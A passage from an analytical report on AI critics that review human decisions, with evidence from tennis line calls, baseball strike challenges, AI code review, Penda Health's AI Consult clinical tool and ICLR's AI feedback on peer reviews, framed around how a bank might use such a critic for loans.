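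Officials were more likely to call the closest balls "in" when their calls could be reviewed. They wrongly called about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line "in" without review, and this share rose by 8.6 percentage points with review. The share of balls landing up to 20 mm inside the line that they wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points. The table gives the unadjusted figures for all balls within 100 mm of the line.

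| Errors per 100 close calls | First call, no review | First call, with review | After challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball was out, official called it in | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Ball was in, official called it out | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

The likely reason is that wrong "out" calls are more awkward to correct. If an official wrongly calls a ball in and Hawk-Eye reverses the call, the rally is already over and the point is settled. A wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued, so the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Officials also adjusted within matches. After Hawk-Eye exposed a mistake, their close calls shifted in the other direction, and the shift was larger if the mistake was a wrong "out" call. A senior official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to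 call more balls in.

Officials made slightly fewer mistakes overall on their first calls, but the improvement, an estimated 1.1 percentage points after adjusting for differences between the matches, is not statistically significant. The researchers found no sign that officials took less care because Hawk-Eye would catch their errors. However, the mistake rate on serves within 20 mm of the line rose by about seven percentage points from 32%, although officials improved on serves that landed slightly further away. A shift in judgement may cause the most mistakes where the ball is too fast for extra care to help.

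Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random. When the researchers compared only tournaments that appeared both with and without review, the shift towards "in" calls was in the same direction but smaller and no longer statistically significant. A private comment to a loan officer is also much less embarrassing than a reversal on a stadium screen, so expecting criticism may affect the officer's decisions less.

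Even so, the study shows a weakness in testing a critic on old files, because such a test assumes that officers will keep making the same mistakes. In tennis, a test on old calls would have predicted 10.2 remaining errors per 100 close calls, but the actual figure was 9.0. The test would therefore have understated the value of review if all errors are equally bad, but overstated it if wrongly calling a ball in is more than about four times as bad as wrongly calling it out. In lending, the kind of mistake officers shift towards could matter a great deal. If the critic reviews only approvals, an officer can avoid every objection by refusing doubtful applicants, and the critic's records will show nothing unusual.

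### When review happens only on request

A bank could also have its critic look at a decision only when somebody asks. Major League Baseball introduced this kind of review in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it didn't. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call, and an automated system then makes the final decision. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the system upholds the umpire's call.

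Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed about 4.1 million calls from 2015 to August 2026, including those that players challenged in the new season. The system overturned 54% of the challenged calls. The zone that umpires called also shrank towards the automated one by more than earlier trends predicted. Among fastballs near the edge, umpires called strikes on 25% of those outside the zone, down from 42%, and still called balls on about 15% of those inside it. For changeups, a slower pitch, the rate of wrong "ball" calls rose from 13% to 18%. As in tennis, officials mainly changed where they drew the line, while their consistency in applying it continued its earlier trend.

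The league redefined the strike zone in the same year, so we can't attribute all of the change to review. The researchers adjusted for the new definition, but every umpire faced both changes at once. Changes after individual reversals are easier to connect to the review system. After it changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger zone at that edge for the rest of the game. The opposite ruling was followed by a weaker and statistically uncertain shift in the other direction. Neither shift was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game, so occasional corrections may not teach people much that lasts.

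Players also left many mistakes unchallenged. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, batters challenged it 19–30% of the time and the fielding side 31–65%, even though they had challenges left. They could not see the pitch's exact location, and their decisions were more closely related to what they could observe than to what the system would have measured. So an unchallenged call was weak evidence that the umpire had been right.

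Review on request would probably be more lopsided in a bank than in baseball, where both teams have a reason to challenge. An applicant who receives a loan they can't afford is unlikely to ask for a review, so officers would mostly hear about wrongful refusals. If they responded as the tennis officials did, they would begin to approve more doubtful loans. The bank could counter this by having the critic also review a random sample of approvals.

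## Using an AI reviewer on code

Many AI critics already comment on everyday software work, usually without anyone asking them to. Developers' tools keep every comment and every later edit, so code review provides much more evidence about critics in daily use than lending does.

### How code review works

A developer who wants to change a program edits a copy of it and submits the edits as a pull request, which is a proposal to add them to the shared version. Reviewers, usually colleagues, look at the changed lines and comment on particular ones. A reviewer might point out that the program crashes when a list is empty. The author corrects the code or explains why it is fine, sometimes over several rounds. Once a reviewer approves the pull request, somebody merges it, adding the edits to the shared version. Reviewing also teaches colleagues how the program works.

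The author can run an AI reviewer privately before submitting a change, the AI can post comments as soon as the pull request appears, or a human reviewer can consult it. Normally it only comments, so it is a critic, and the people who approve and merge the change make the decisions. But a project's settings can give its comments more force. If the project requires every comment to be closed before a merge, each AI comment becomes a weak block, since the author can often close it without fixing anything. If the AI's review is a check that the pull request must pass, an objection stops the merge until the review passes or somebody with special rights overrides it.

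### An experiment with 29 developers

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how an AI review affects the human review that follows. They recruited 29 developers with a median of ten years' programming experience and planted 48 faults in small programs, such as a to-do list and a maze generator. About 70% of the faults made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating a passage. The rest made the program do the wrong thing.

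The researchers assigned each developer three programs, one under each of these conditions:

- The developer reviewed the program without help.
- The developer started from a review by GPT-4 and could delete, reword or add comments.
- The developer started from a review that named every planted fault. The researchers had written it themselves and had ChatGPT reword it, but told the developers that it was automatic. This simulated a perfect AI reviewer.

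Some developers did not finish, so the researchers analysed 72 reviews, 24 for each condition.

| | No help | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues of any kind reported per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues the developers added themselves | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
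| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews made the final reviews longer without making them better at catching the planted faults. The extra issues were mostly minor. On a scale from 1 to 3, two outside developers rated the severity of the planted faults at 2.2 on average and that of GPT-4's other points at 1.6. GPT-4 missed some serious faults, including a number converter that used base 8 where it needed base 16. It reported no issues in one program with four planted faults.

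On average, GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted faults, and the developers kept 89% of its points. They therefore found few of the faults that GPT-4 had missed. If they had searched the rest of the code as well as unaided developers did, they would have found half of the remaining 58%, for a total of about 71%. That estimate is probably too high, since faults that an AI misses may be hard for people to find too, but the developers fell well short of it. The reviews seem to have helped them find some faults they would have missed, while distracting them from others they would have found. The developers also had no way to tell what a review had left out, and they added no more points of their own to incomplete reviews than to complete ones.

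Neither kind of AI review saved developers time. They took longer on average with a review than without one, although the differences could be due to chance. Even a perfect review takes time to read, understand and check against the code.

The study is small. Within its margin of error, developers with GPT-4's review might find anywhere from about a third to two thirds of the planted faults, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. GPT-4 is also several generations old. Current AI reviewers can read the rest of the project and run tests, and they probably miss fewer serious faults. Contractors working with CriticGPT, also an older model, still wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. But a better AI would not necessarily lead people to search the code it had not commented on.

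A more recent experiment measured developers' preferences instead of the faults they found, so it does not settle this. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) had ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar review two real pull requests each. For one, the AI started with a summary and a list of possible concerns. For the other, it only answered questions, a design the researchers chose partly because of Tufano and colleagues' findings. The developers generally preferred the AI to go first, especially when the change was large or the code unfamiliar, but that may also be the design that steers them most.

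Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the human reviewer has submitted comments, though they accept that this would not save time. A bank might use the same remedy for anchoring.

### What happens to AI comments in real projects

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 open-source GitHub projects, from 2022 to November 2025. AI reviewers started 56% of them. Many comments included replacement code that the code's author could adopt directly.

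| | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions with replacement code | 88,011 | 25,673 |
| Share adopted | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Approximate number adopted | 14,600 | 14,500 |
| Average change in lines of code per adopted suggestion | +0.24 | +0.09 |
| Average change in complexity per adopted suggestion | +0.04 | −0.06 |

AI reviewers contributed about as many adopted changes as human reviewers did, but they made more than three times as many suggestions. Developers adopted about one in six of the AI suggestions, compared with more than half of the human ones.

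A suggestion that nobody adopts can still be useful. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if the merged code was closer to it than to the original. Of the 383 unadopted AI suggestions they examined that had received replies, about 29% were wrong and 16% were unnecessary, but in 24% of cases the developer had fixed the problem differently. This is one reason the adoption rate is a misleading measure of a critic's influence, as a later section explains.

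Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an AI started ended without a reply, while about half of the conversations between people continued beyond the first comment. Some authors acted on the AI's comments without replying, since about a quarter of its conversations about human-written code led directly to a related change. That leaves roughly 60% with neither a reply nor a related change, and the record is not enough to tell whether the author rejected those comments or never read them.

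The increases in size and complexity are statistically significant but small. Complexity here means the number of separate paths through the code, which grows with every added condition. A hundred adopted AI suggestions add about 24 lines, compared with nine for a hundred human ones. Only nine of the 111 measures the researchers calculated differed significantly. Some extra lines are useful, such as those that add a missing safety check. One AI product, Greptile, reduced complexity on average.

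The comparison between AI and human reviewers is also uneven. The study covers only active projects in which AI had reviewed at least 100 pull requests, so it misses projects that tried an AI reviewer and quickly gave it up. An AI reviewer often comments on every pull request, while people choose where to comment, and a human reviewer may be the person who must approve the change. Some of the "human" comments may have come from an AI, because the researchers could identify AI reviewers only by their account names. The most recent data are a year old, and AI reviewers have improved since.

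The study includes 928 conversations in which an AI reviewed AI-written code. In 872 of them, the AI reviewed its own code, so it was especially likely to miss the same problems it had missed while writing.

### Why a closed comment may not mean a repaired fault

Companies often report a simpler figure than adoption, which is the share of AI comments that developers have closed or "resolved". Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, shows how this can go wrong. In his example, a reviewer comments that a function accepts a quantity of −3, although it should reject zero and all negative numbers. The code then changes four times:

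1. The author reformats the lines. The comment now refers to lines that no longer exist in that form, so it counts as outdated, but the function still accepts −3.
2. The author adds a check that rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. The reviewer's own example now works correctly.
3. The author moves the check to another function and corrects it. The fault is now repaired.
4. Somebody later edits that other function, and zero gets through again. The comment stays closed.

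Alenezi generated 441 histories of this kind from small programs and compared ways of deciding whether a fault was gone. One rule treated a comment as resolved once the lines it referred to had changed. This rule wrongly passed 73% of the versions that still contained the fault. Repeating the reviewer's example as a test after every relevant edit reduced the figure to 37%, and using three tests reduced it to 11%. Continued testing with three tests caught 80% of the faults that came back, while a method that stopped after its first success caught none.

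These histories are artificial, and the 73% depends on how many cosmetic edits and partial repairs Alenezi put into them, so it is not an estimate of how often real projects close comments on unrepaired faults. Zhong and colleagues provide some evidence from real projects. In 11% of the 383 unadopted suggestions they examined, somebody said the problem was fixed, but the researchers found no matching edit. Some of those fixes may have been made elsewhere.

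A company's resolution rate is not a reliable measure of how often developers fix the code. Alenezi cites a report from the appliance maker Beko that developers resolved 73.8% of its AI reviewer's comments. He also cites a figure of 7.5% from Google, which isn't comparable because it is the share of all reviewers' comments that code authors addressed by applying an AI-suggested edit.

GitHub's Copilot reviewer can now resolve comments automatically, using a method that GitHub has not published. If a project blocks merges until every comment is resolved, an AI that resolves comments also decides when to lift the block. A team could have the AI record which version of the code it checked and how, and reopen a comment if the code it depends on changes.

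### What developers at a large company report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large, unnamed multinational software company in July and August 2026. Of those surveyed, 93% had seen an AI reviewer comment on pull requests they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for their own reviews.

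Among the developers who responded, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made it worse. 68% said AI had made them faster and 11% said slower. These are the opinions of only 9% of the developers invited, at a company that encourages AI use. In contrast, the time measurements in the 2024 experiment showed no saving.

More than half of the same developers said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and a similar share found them too long or complicated that often. Trivial complaints were that frequent for 42% of the developers, and inaccurate comments for 35%. One interviewee said that some comments sound plausible but make no sense, and that code authors who follow them "introduce problems". Such cases add to the disruption rate. Another said that people now ignored an AI reviewer because its early versions had produced so many unhelpful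 comments.

AI review also did not seem to relieve the pressure on reviewers. AI helps developers write code faster, so reviewers get more and larger pull requests. Developers who used AI for reviewing found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't, perhaps because the busiest were the most likely to try it. Asked what had changed since AI began writing code, 47% said their reviews were more often less thorough than they wanted, and 19% said this happened less often. After relying on AI, almost half worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. The developers suggested no remedy for this problem, though they did for most of the others with AI review.

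One of the remedies they found most helpful was to have the author, or an AI, check the code before a person reviews it. A team could combine this with Tufano and colleagues' advice by showing the AI's comments only to the author, before the human review. The reviewer would then see cleaner code without being directed to particular lines. None of these studies tested the combination, and the reviewer might still take less care after learning that an AI had checked the code.

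### Is human review declining?

Some companies have removed human review from parts of their work. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Elsewhere, the evidence suggests that people still review most changes but write fewer comments per line of code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares pull requests from early 2024 with those from October 2025 to June 2026, across about 2,100 open-source repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on changes with detectable AI use as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes without detectable AI use.

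The share of changes that received a human review fell much less. It stayed near 80% for changes without detectable AI use and was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use. That difference disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. But for accounts that submit pull requests in bulk, the share fell from about 50% to below 30%. There were only 42 such accounts, and the median was 40% when the researchers followed the same active projects throughout.

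The number of comments per line fell partly because there was more code to review. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024, or 2.83 times as much. With the same number of comments, the number per line would fall to about 35% of its earlier level, so reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before.

The comment rate is also only a rough measure of how closely reviewers read code. Reviewers can read carefully without commenting, and AI may have fixed small faults that people used to comment on. But an approval does not prove that anybody read the code. Developers can use AI without leaving a trace, so the changes without detectable AI use almost certainly include some that AI wrote. All the projects are open-source, so the figures may not apply to companies' private code.

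Another dataset points in the opposite direction. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025 more than half of the AI-written pull requests that projects merged had no human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written ones. Projects seem to have trusted AI-written code at first and then become more careful. However, for 40% of the AI-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had told the AI to write it. Whether human oversight looks stronger or weaker depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

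A person can take part in a code review and still contribute very little. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), a separate study by Zhong's group, analysed 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects. When AI agents started the review or several of them took part, an agent usually inspected the code and posted a summary, and a person then added one short comment. In one case the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project then merged the change.

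In two of the three groups of projects, these reviews reached a decision faster, relative to the size of the change, than reviews by people alone. They also showed more signs of poor practice, but mainly on a measure of how often the same reviewer handles an author's work. An AI that reviews everything will score badly on that measure even if it catches every fault. The study doesn't show whether these reviews caught more or fewer faults.

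### When silence works as approval

When people check code less closely, they are less likely to catch faults that the AI reviewer misses. Suppose 100 pull requests each contain one serious fault, and authors fix everything the AI reports. The table shows how many faults reach the shared version with a weak AI reviewer, which finds 42, and with a stronger one, which finds 80.

| What the human reviewer does | Faults merged with the weak AI | Faults merged with the strong AI |
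|---|---|---|
| Searches all the code and finds half of what the AI missed | 29 | 10 |
| Looks mainly where the AI pointed and finds one in seven of the rest | 50 | 17 |
| Approves whenever the AI has no objection | 58 | 20 |

The 42% and one-in-seven rates roughly match the 2024 experiment, and the other rates are invented. In the last row, code is merged because the AI did not flag it, and it stays merged unless somebody later reverses it. The AI effectively decides those pull requests, although nobody gave it the power to merge. Requiring a person to approve every merge does not prevent this if the person approves whatever the AI does not flag.

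Giving up a careful human review doubles the number of merged faults in both columns, which means ten more faults with the stronger AI and 29 more with the weaker one. A team might reasonably accept ten more if automated tests catch some of them and the team can quickly reverse a bad merge. A bank has less protection, since a bad loan can go unnoticed until the payments stop.

A team can check for this by counting the changes it merges without any human comment and reviewing a random sample of them without the AI's help. Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter check for companies that develop advanced AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they could not, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it. Nobody has tried this yet, and rare failures would take many audits to find. If the people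 responsible could not explain 10% of the work, 22 random audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one case. If they could not explain 5%, the same chance would require 45 audits.

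## Using an AI checker in clinics and peer review

A software team can test its code and reverse a bad merge, but a clinic may find out about a wrong prescription only if the patient comes back. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an AI critic called AI Consult to catch such mistakes while the patient is still there. Two large studies have compared Penda's clinicians with and without the tool. Both checked the clinicians' work and also followed up with the patients, which is still unusual in research on AI critics.

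### How AI Consult works

Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and an internship, treat most of Penda's patients. During a visit, the officer types the patient's complaint, history, test orders, diagnosis and prescriptions into an electronic record. Whenever the officer finishes one of these fields and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The reply takes about three seconds and comes in one of three colours:

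- Green means that the model has no concerns. The officer sees a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. The officer sees a bell and can choose whether to open the comment.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient. The officer has to view and acknowledge the comment before continuing.

After a red alert, the officer can change the decision or keep it. AI Consult cannot prescribe a drug or stop a prescription, so the officer still makes the decision. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an officer who diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult pointed out the anaemia, and the officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

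Penda had to experiment with the timing of the check. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version commented only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Checking each field as the officer completes it avoids that problem but lets the tool influence the later parts of the assessment.

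### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given about half of its clinicians access to AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table covers the main period of the study, from March onwards.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
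|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the physicians found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the tool, and a treatment error in more than half. With a base error rate that high, the net-effect formula favours using a critic.

However, the physicians judged written records, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who gave good care but wrote little could therefore appear to have made more errors. The physicians agreed with each other only moderately better than chance about which visits contained errors. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and co-wrote the paper with Penda.

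The benefit looked larger when AI models rated the records instead. GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while physicians found 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because an AI had already checked the same notes during the visit. A hospital that tested its AI critic using only AI raters might therefore overestimate the benefit.

At first, in February, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI Consult, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda also ran the tool invisibly for the comparison group, so it could track unresolved red alerts in both groups. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with one. Penda then made the tool faster, had colleagues coach each other, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who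 saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who didn't.

The alerts had the same formal force throughout, so most of the change probably came from the coaching, the comparisons and the faster replies. But ranking people by unresolved alerts rewards them for accepting wrong alerts as well as right ones, and for clearing alerts by adding a sentence to the note without changing the treatment. A bank that ranked its officers this way would need to credit them for correctly rejecting an objection.

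### Clinicians changed their work before the alert

Clinicians with AI Consult also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of any field came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while in the comparison group it stayed at 45–50%. The clinicians had therefore changed what they wrote before the tool checked it.

Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. Clinicians may have discovered which mistakes they often made and stopped making them. They may also have taken more care because they expected a check, or learned what to write in a note to avoid alerts. First alerts about treatment fell by 10–15 percentage points too, so fuller patient histories are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers did not test whether the clinicians would keep their new habits without the tool.

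If clinicians did learn from the tool, counting the alerts they act on would understate its benefit, because mistakes they no longer make produce no alerts.

### What a green tick is worth

Penda added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. The tick saves them time, but they could also take it as approval, which the physicians' ratings show would be risky.

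| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in choosing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The colours were informative about diagnosis and treatment, but a third of visits with a green tick for treatment still contained a treatment error. The colours gave the clinician almost no information about the choice of tests.

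Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had AI Consult. In three of those seven, the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative. In another three, its alerts might have prevented or reduced harm if the clinician had seen and followed them. One of these patients was an infant with low oxygen levels who died early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, although 12 reports are too few to rule that out.

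### The 2026 randomised trial

The 2025 study asked patients whether they felt better after eight days. The share who did not was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it. That difference could be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the effect on patients more carefully in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026).

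Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Family physicians reviewed each reported failure, also without knowing which group the patient was in.

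Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are therefore compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a slight harm.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Without adjustment, the odds ratio is about 1.08, slightly in favour of working without the tool. This probably differs from the adjusted result because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the unadjusted ratio reflects differences between clinics as well as any effect of the tool.

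An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse the result.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients are at Clinic A, where treatment fails more often. Random assignment makes such imbalances less likely, but they can still occur when about 100 officers with different workloads are spread over 16 clinics.

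The adjusted figure is the better guide because Agweyu and colleagues' model allows each clinic and each officer to have a different underlying failure rate. But the figure still rests on only 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic. They also report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them, so this is weaker support than it sounds.

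The trial did not show that AI Consult reduces treatment failure. Its results make a large effect unlikely, but a small benefit is still quite possible.

### Why better notes need not mean healthier patients

The trial did find better records. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The odds of a higher rating on each were about 1.7 times as great with the tool. There are several reasons why these improvements might not have led to better health for patients.

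The simplest explanation is that treatment rarely fails within two weeks, whatever the officer does. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common conditions clear up without much treatment. If failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the 2025 study, the failure rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.7%, but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a drop to 1%. Deaths and hospital admissions matter more but are rarer still, and detecting a modest effect on them could take more than 100,000 patients.

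The officers' notes may also have improved more than the care they gave. AI Consult let officers copy parts of its suggestions into the record, so some of the better diagnoses and plans may have been copied from the AI. Measures of what officers did changed much less. Among patients with a high fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it, and the correct use of antibiotics did not improve. The trial also found no clear difference in the treatment of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these groups were small, so the tool could have had effects that the researchers missed.

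Patients' behaviour after a visit is also an imperfect measure of their care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who were prescribed inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those prescribed only appropriate ones. Patients may have been more satisfied when they left with a medicine, even if they didn't need it. A critic that stops unnecessary prescriptions could therefore make some outcomes look worse.

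The trial began in the same network of clinics only four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some officers in the comparison group may have recently used AI Consult. If it had taught them to avoid common mistakes, they would still have had that benefit during the trial, and the difference between the groups would have been smaller.

A clinic might still want the tool. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower with it, and the AI cost about four cents per patient, not counting software and coaching. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, whereas in the 2025 study they had taken about three minutes longer with the tool.

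For a bank, the equivalent of the better notes would be loan files with fuller explanations. These are useful, but the bank would still need to find out whether fewer loans went wrong.

### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues also had the physicians examine 1,000 red alerts from the trial. For each one, the physicians judged the AI's advice, recorded whether the officer had followed it, and decided whether the officer's choice was justified.

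| | Number of alerts |
|---|---|
| **Quality of the advice** | |
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |
| **What the officer did** | |
| Followed it fully | 195 |
| Followed it partly | 573 |
| Did not follow it | 232 |
| **Whether that choice was justified** | |
| Justified | 284 |
| Not justified | 716 |

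The argument for preferring an AI critic assumes that a person will filter out its mistakes. Only 4.2% of AI Consult's advice was unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, but the officers rejected 232 of its recommendations (23.2%). At least 150 of those were safe and appropriate, even if the officers rejected every unsafe, inappropriate or neutral recommendation.

Rejected advice cannot explain all the unjustified choices, because the officers followed the advice at least partly in 484 or more of the 716 cases. Since nearly all the advice was sound, the most likely explanation is that they often followed one part of a recommendation and left out another part that mattered. Similarly, the American physicians who worked with an AI assistant on specialist referrals often left out its good suggestions.

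So these officers seem to have lost more from ignoring good advice than from accepting bad advice. We cannot tell from the totals how many of the 42 unsafe or inappropriate recommendations they rejected, so we do not know how good they were at catching bad advice. An officer who rejects a quarter of all advice at random will also reject about a quarter of the unsafe advice, without any skill at recognising it.

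Making the alerts binding could have left patients better or worse off overall. The assumption least favourable to the AI is that the officers had rejected all 42 unsafe or inappropriate recommendations. Binding alerts would then have imposed those 42, along with at least 150 sound ones that the officers had rejected. Patients would have been worse off only if a bad recommendation did more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a sound one did good. That could easily happen in medicine, since a dangerous drug can do far more harm than an omitted blood test.

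Officers also have information that the AI lacks, because it receives only what they type, and it can misjudge even that. One clinician in the 2025 study complained that it gave red alerts for injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. If an officer rejected advice for a good reason but never wrote it down, the physicians could have judged a sensible choice unjustified.

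Splitting each recommendation into separate actions, so that an officer has to accept or reject each one, might be a better remedy than binding alerts. Penda's earlier coaching also seems to have made clinicians respond to more alerts without taking away their final say. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, and GPT-4o is now several generations old. A current model with good coaching might therefore do better, but neither study tested that combination.

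### An AI that criticises peer reviewers

In peer review, researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference decides whether to accept it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest AI conferences, received more than 11,000 papers for 2025 and assigned about four reviewers to each. It used an AI critic to comment on the reviews, not on the papers.

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, describe how it worked:

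1. A reviewer submits a review, and the system waits an hour so that the reviewer can correct small slips.
2. Two copies of a language model read the paper and the review. They look for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answers, and unprofessional remarks.
3. Another copy merges their comments, and a fourth removes those that are wrong or trivial. A fifth puts the rest into a standard format.
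4. Automated tests check the result, for example to make sure that it does more than praise the reviewer.
5. The reviewer receives the comments and can revise the review or ignore them. The authors of the paper never see them, and neither do the senior researchers who handle its reviews.

For instance, if a reviewer wrote that a paper should be tested on other tasks, the AI might suggest naming those tasks and asking what difficulties they would involve. It was not supposed to add its own criticisms, and it did not see the reviewer's scores.

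The researchers randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and 22,364 for comparison. The AI commented on 18,946 of the reviews selected for feedback. Most of the others were already good enough that it had nothing to suggest. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments and 9.4% of those in the comparison group.

| | With AI feedback | Without AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average words added to the review | 21 | 7 |
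| Average length of the authors' response | 855 words | 807 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's reply | 116 words | 110 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score before the discussion | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Reviewers who changed a score during the discussion | 31.7% | 30.6% |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

Longer discussions suggest that authors and reviewers engaged more with each other, but length is a weak measure of quality. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Zou and Thakkar, in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, summarise this as an improvement in 89% of cases, but the 100 reviews came only from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the AI's suggestions. Overall, reviewers adopted about 18% of the suggestions, close to the 17% adoption rate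 for AI suggestions in open-source code review.

The feedback had no detectable effect on the papers' average scores. The acceptance rate was 1.5 percentage points higher for papers with at least one review selected for feedback than for papers with none, but the difference is not statistically significant. The feedback may still have affected acceptance. With roughly 7,700 papers in one group and 3,850 in the other, the results are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about three percentage points. If the 1.5-point difference were real, it would amount to about 115 extra accepted papers.

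Zou and Thakkar note that the system was meant to improve the discussion, not to argue for or against papers. It probably had little influence on decisions because it prompted reviewers to explain their opinions instead of offering opinions of its own. A bank could copy this by having its critic prompt an officer to identify the document that supports a vague reason for refusing a loan.

### What reviewers thought of the feedback

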